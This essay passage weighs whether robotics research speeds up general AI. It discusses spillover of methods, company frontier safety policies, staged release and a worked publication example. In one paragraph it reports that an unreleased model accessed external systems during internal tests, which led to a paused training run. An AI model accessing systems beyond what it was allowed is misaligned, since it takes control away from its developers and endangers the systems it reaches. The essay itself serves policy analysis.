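The benefits of robots are easier to predict than the harm from slightly faster AI. Robots already inspect structures underwater, which spares divers a dangerous job. Better ones could search burning buildings, lift patients so that nurses don't get hurt doing it, and help disabled people live at home. They could also do jobs that employers cannot fill.

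Care robots are a hard case. Every home is different, so a robot that helps people at home probably needs to learn new tasks and cope with unfamiliar objects, and the methods that make this possible may also be the most useful to other AI. Current models are not ready for such work. In its April 2026 model card for *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robot models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare. People who need care therefore have a lot to gain from further research, and they could lose much of that benefit if developers avoided every general method.

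Most robotics projects probably bring general AI forward by days at most, and some may delay it. A roboticist who quits to avoid speeding up AI and then takes a job improving software agents would probably speed it up more.

An important method may not stay secret for long. If another laboratory is a month from the same discovery, withholding the method delays AI progress in other fields by a month at most. A laboratory that withholds it also loses the credit, and with it some influence over how people use the method. But publishing is also less valuable in this case, because patients and factory workers would wait only a month longer for the benefits without it.

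Some companies argue that they should build powerful AI first because they are more responsible than their competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company can reliably keep a large lead. They add that even if it could, spending more on safety research might reduce the risk further.

Developers can show restraint even when they face competition. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). However, OpenAI paused the run to improve safeguards, not to delay general AI for its own sake.

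Some people want general AI sooner because it could cure diseases and make everyone richer. About 170,000 people die every day. If general AI could prevent a fifth of those deaths, a two-day delay would lead to about 68,000 more deaths. People who accept this calculation should welcome spillover from robotics. But the calculation for restraint gave a similar figure, 53,000, and it would give the larger one if each month of preparation reduced the risk of extinction by twice as much. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous general AI is and whether a delay would make it safer, and robotics research cannot settle either question.

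### Which kinds of robotics work carry over most easily?

Nobody has measured how readily different kinds of robotics work carry over to other AI. The order below, from most to least likely to carry over, is a judgement based on the history of robot methods and the experiments with robot data.

| Kind of work | Why it might or might not carry over |
|---|---|
| General learning algorithms | They can work on any kind of data. Developers used PPO for language models with almost no change to its formula. |
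| Large training runs that mix robot and general data | Robot data can change a general model directly, but experiments have not shown that it improves unrelated abilities. |
| Perception | Other AI also uses images, but gains from robot images have often disappeared on other researchers' tests. |
| Motion control for one machine | The solution depends on that machine's joints, weight and motors. |
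| Mechanical hardware | A better gearbox contains nothing that a language model could use. |

The top two concerns would change places if robot data turned out to improve programming or reasoning. Mixed training would then be the greater concern, because it affects a general model without anyone having to notice and adopt a new method. For now, the evidence from PPO is much stronger than any from mixed training.

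Even hardware could bring general AI closer by another route, if robots helped to build data centres.

A project's subject can be a poor guide to where it belongs in this order. Google DeepMind reports that its robot-control model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. The resulting controller is useful only for that robot, but a better way to learn from so few examples could be useful in many fields.

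One robot can also depend on several kinds of research. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a system in which one model plans and checks a task while a vision-language-action (VLA) model carries out the movements. The planning model handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Methods for tracking a long plan seem more likely than methods for moving a gripper to help a software agent.

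The student who asked about continual learning had chosen a subject in the top row. Someone with the same worry could instead work on hardware or on control for a particular machine, and a funder could favour such projects.

### What company safety policies cover

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both develop general models and robots, and have policies on the most severe risks from AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not mention robots. It tracks whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Its highest biological threshold covers a model that can make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. That equipment might include robots, but the threshold is there because of the danger from biological weapons.

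OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, does not mention robots either. Its risk categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has similar categories, none specific to robots.

Under these policies, companies assess models, not discoveries by human researchers. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as having their own very good mid-career research engineer would. A roboticist's discovery that sped up AI research as much would not trigger any safeguards, but if the company used it to train a more capable model, the policy could apply to that model.

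Adding robot data to an existing general model could also trigger a new assessment. Google checks new versions for material improvements, considering the model's origins, size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general tests. It does a full assessment if the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. OpenAI assesses updates that produce unexpectedly large gains. If the original model was below OpenAI's High threshold, a fine-tuned version usually needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

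Training a model on movements can damage its ability to answer questions, and might also weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests. The model would then be riskier without being more capable, which developers could miss if they look only for gains. Under a broader rule for models covered by EU law, OpenAI updates its safety report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds.

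Published information about a robot model does not always show whether its developer has checked for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 by training Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, on additional data about physical tasks. The model card describes tests of whether it follows safety policies and recognises physical hazards, but gives no results for cyberattacks or weapons. Google DeepMind says that its model cards summarise the results of its frontier safety evaluations, and Google has published a separate assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have tested the robot model for these risks without reporting the results on its card.

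### Practical choices and their costs

Developers have several options between publishing everything and abandoning a project. Some are already common in AI, but using them to limit spillover from robotics is mostly a proposal.

| Choice | Is it documented practice? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new method on non-robot tasks before publishing | Proposal, adapted from advice to safety researchers | The laboratory may discover a new use and then have to keep it secret |
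| Report the result of that test | Proposal | Other developers learn that the method is worth trying |
| Release work in stages | Documented for a robot model; a proposal for limiting spillover through code or data | Other researchers cannot check or use the work as soon |
| Reassess a general model after adding robot data | Company policies cover updated models in general; a rule specific to robot data is a proposal | Testing takes money and may delay release |

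Developers can test whether a robotics method also improves other kinds of AI before they publish it. A small laboratory could compare the new method with an established one on programming and written reasoning, using open language models of several sizes. But running this test partly transfers the method to language models. If nobody else had thought of doing that, the laboratory might create the knowledge it was worried about. Testing makes most sense when outsiders would probably try the method on language models anyway.

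Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example of how a laboratory might report the result. They filled in their questionnaire for a project on moral behaviour in text-based games, whose researchers had sped up their experiments by modifying a popular software library to generate text more efficiently. On the form, they acknowledged that this contributed to general capabilities but judged the contribution small because other tools already offered similar speed. A robotics paper could include a similar statement to help other researchers estimate how often spillover occurs, though reporting a large gain would also draw attention to the method.

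Staged release can mean giving a model, code or data to a small group before everyone else. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) listed the model as available only to selected trusted testers. Companies often limit early access to find faults or protect a product, so the restriction is not evidence that Google DeepMind was worried about spillover.

Withholding code does little to stop others from reproducing a method that the paper explains clearly, because a skilled engineer or an AI agent could write a new version. Withholding data is more effective when collecting it again would take thousands of hours of robot work.

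### A worked example

Suppose a university laboratory invents a continual-learning method for care robots. When a robot learns ten chores in sequence, its success on the earlier chores falls by 15 percentage points with ordinary replay, but by only 3 with the new method. The researchers then try the method on a small language model that learns ten office tasks in sequence. The model scores 68% at the end, compared with 60% using replay.

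Before worrying about an 8-point gain, the laboratory should compare its method with the best one already available for language models. If the existing method scores 66%, the new one's advantage is only 2 points, which is within the margin of error on a test of 1,000 questions. The laboratory could then publish as usual, because language-model developers would gain little from the new method.

The decision is harder if no existing method beats replay and the new method's advantage over replay grows with model size. Suppose the advantage is 4 points at 1 billion parameters, 8 at 8 billion and 13 at 30 billion. The method might then help the largest models even more, although the trend could stop.

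The laboratory can then roughly estimate the effect on general AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the method solves continual learning for the most capable models, a 20% chance that continual learning is the last missing piece, and others would need another year to solve it. Publishing would bring general AI forward by 0.2 × 0.2 × 365, or about 15 days on average. If others needed only two months, the figure would be about two days. The researchers may be able to improve the estimate by asking a few trusted colleagues how close other groups are.

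They have four main options:

- Publish everything. Care robots benefit soonest, and so do language models.
- Publish the robot results and the method but leave out the language-model test. This probably achieves little, because a language-model developer could easily repeat the test.
- Publish the robot results now but hold back the method and the language-model results for six months. If others need a year, this reduces the expected effect on general AI from 15 days to about seven. Other roboticists would have to wait to check or build on the work.
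- Keep the method secret permanently. This gives the longest delay, but patients may lose a useful technology and the researchers get no credit for it.

A laboratory that is seriously worried about general AI has a reasonable case for the six-month delay. It should use that time to work with safety researchers on a test for whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after learning new tasks, and publish the test before the method. This would put differential technology development into practice. If another group published a similar method in the meantime, the laboratory would have little reason to keep waiting.

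A laboratory that thinks general AI will be mostly beneficial, or that others are only weeks away, should publish everything.

A company that also develops a leading language model faces a different choice. If it withholds the paper but uses the method in its own model, it slows its competitors but may still speed up progress in general AI. To delay that progress, it would also have to keep the method out of its language models. If it did use the method, a 13-point gain would be a good reason to reassess the new model before release.
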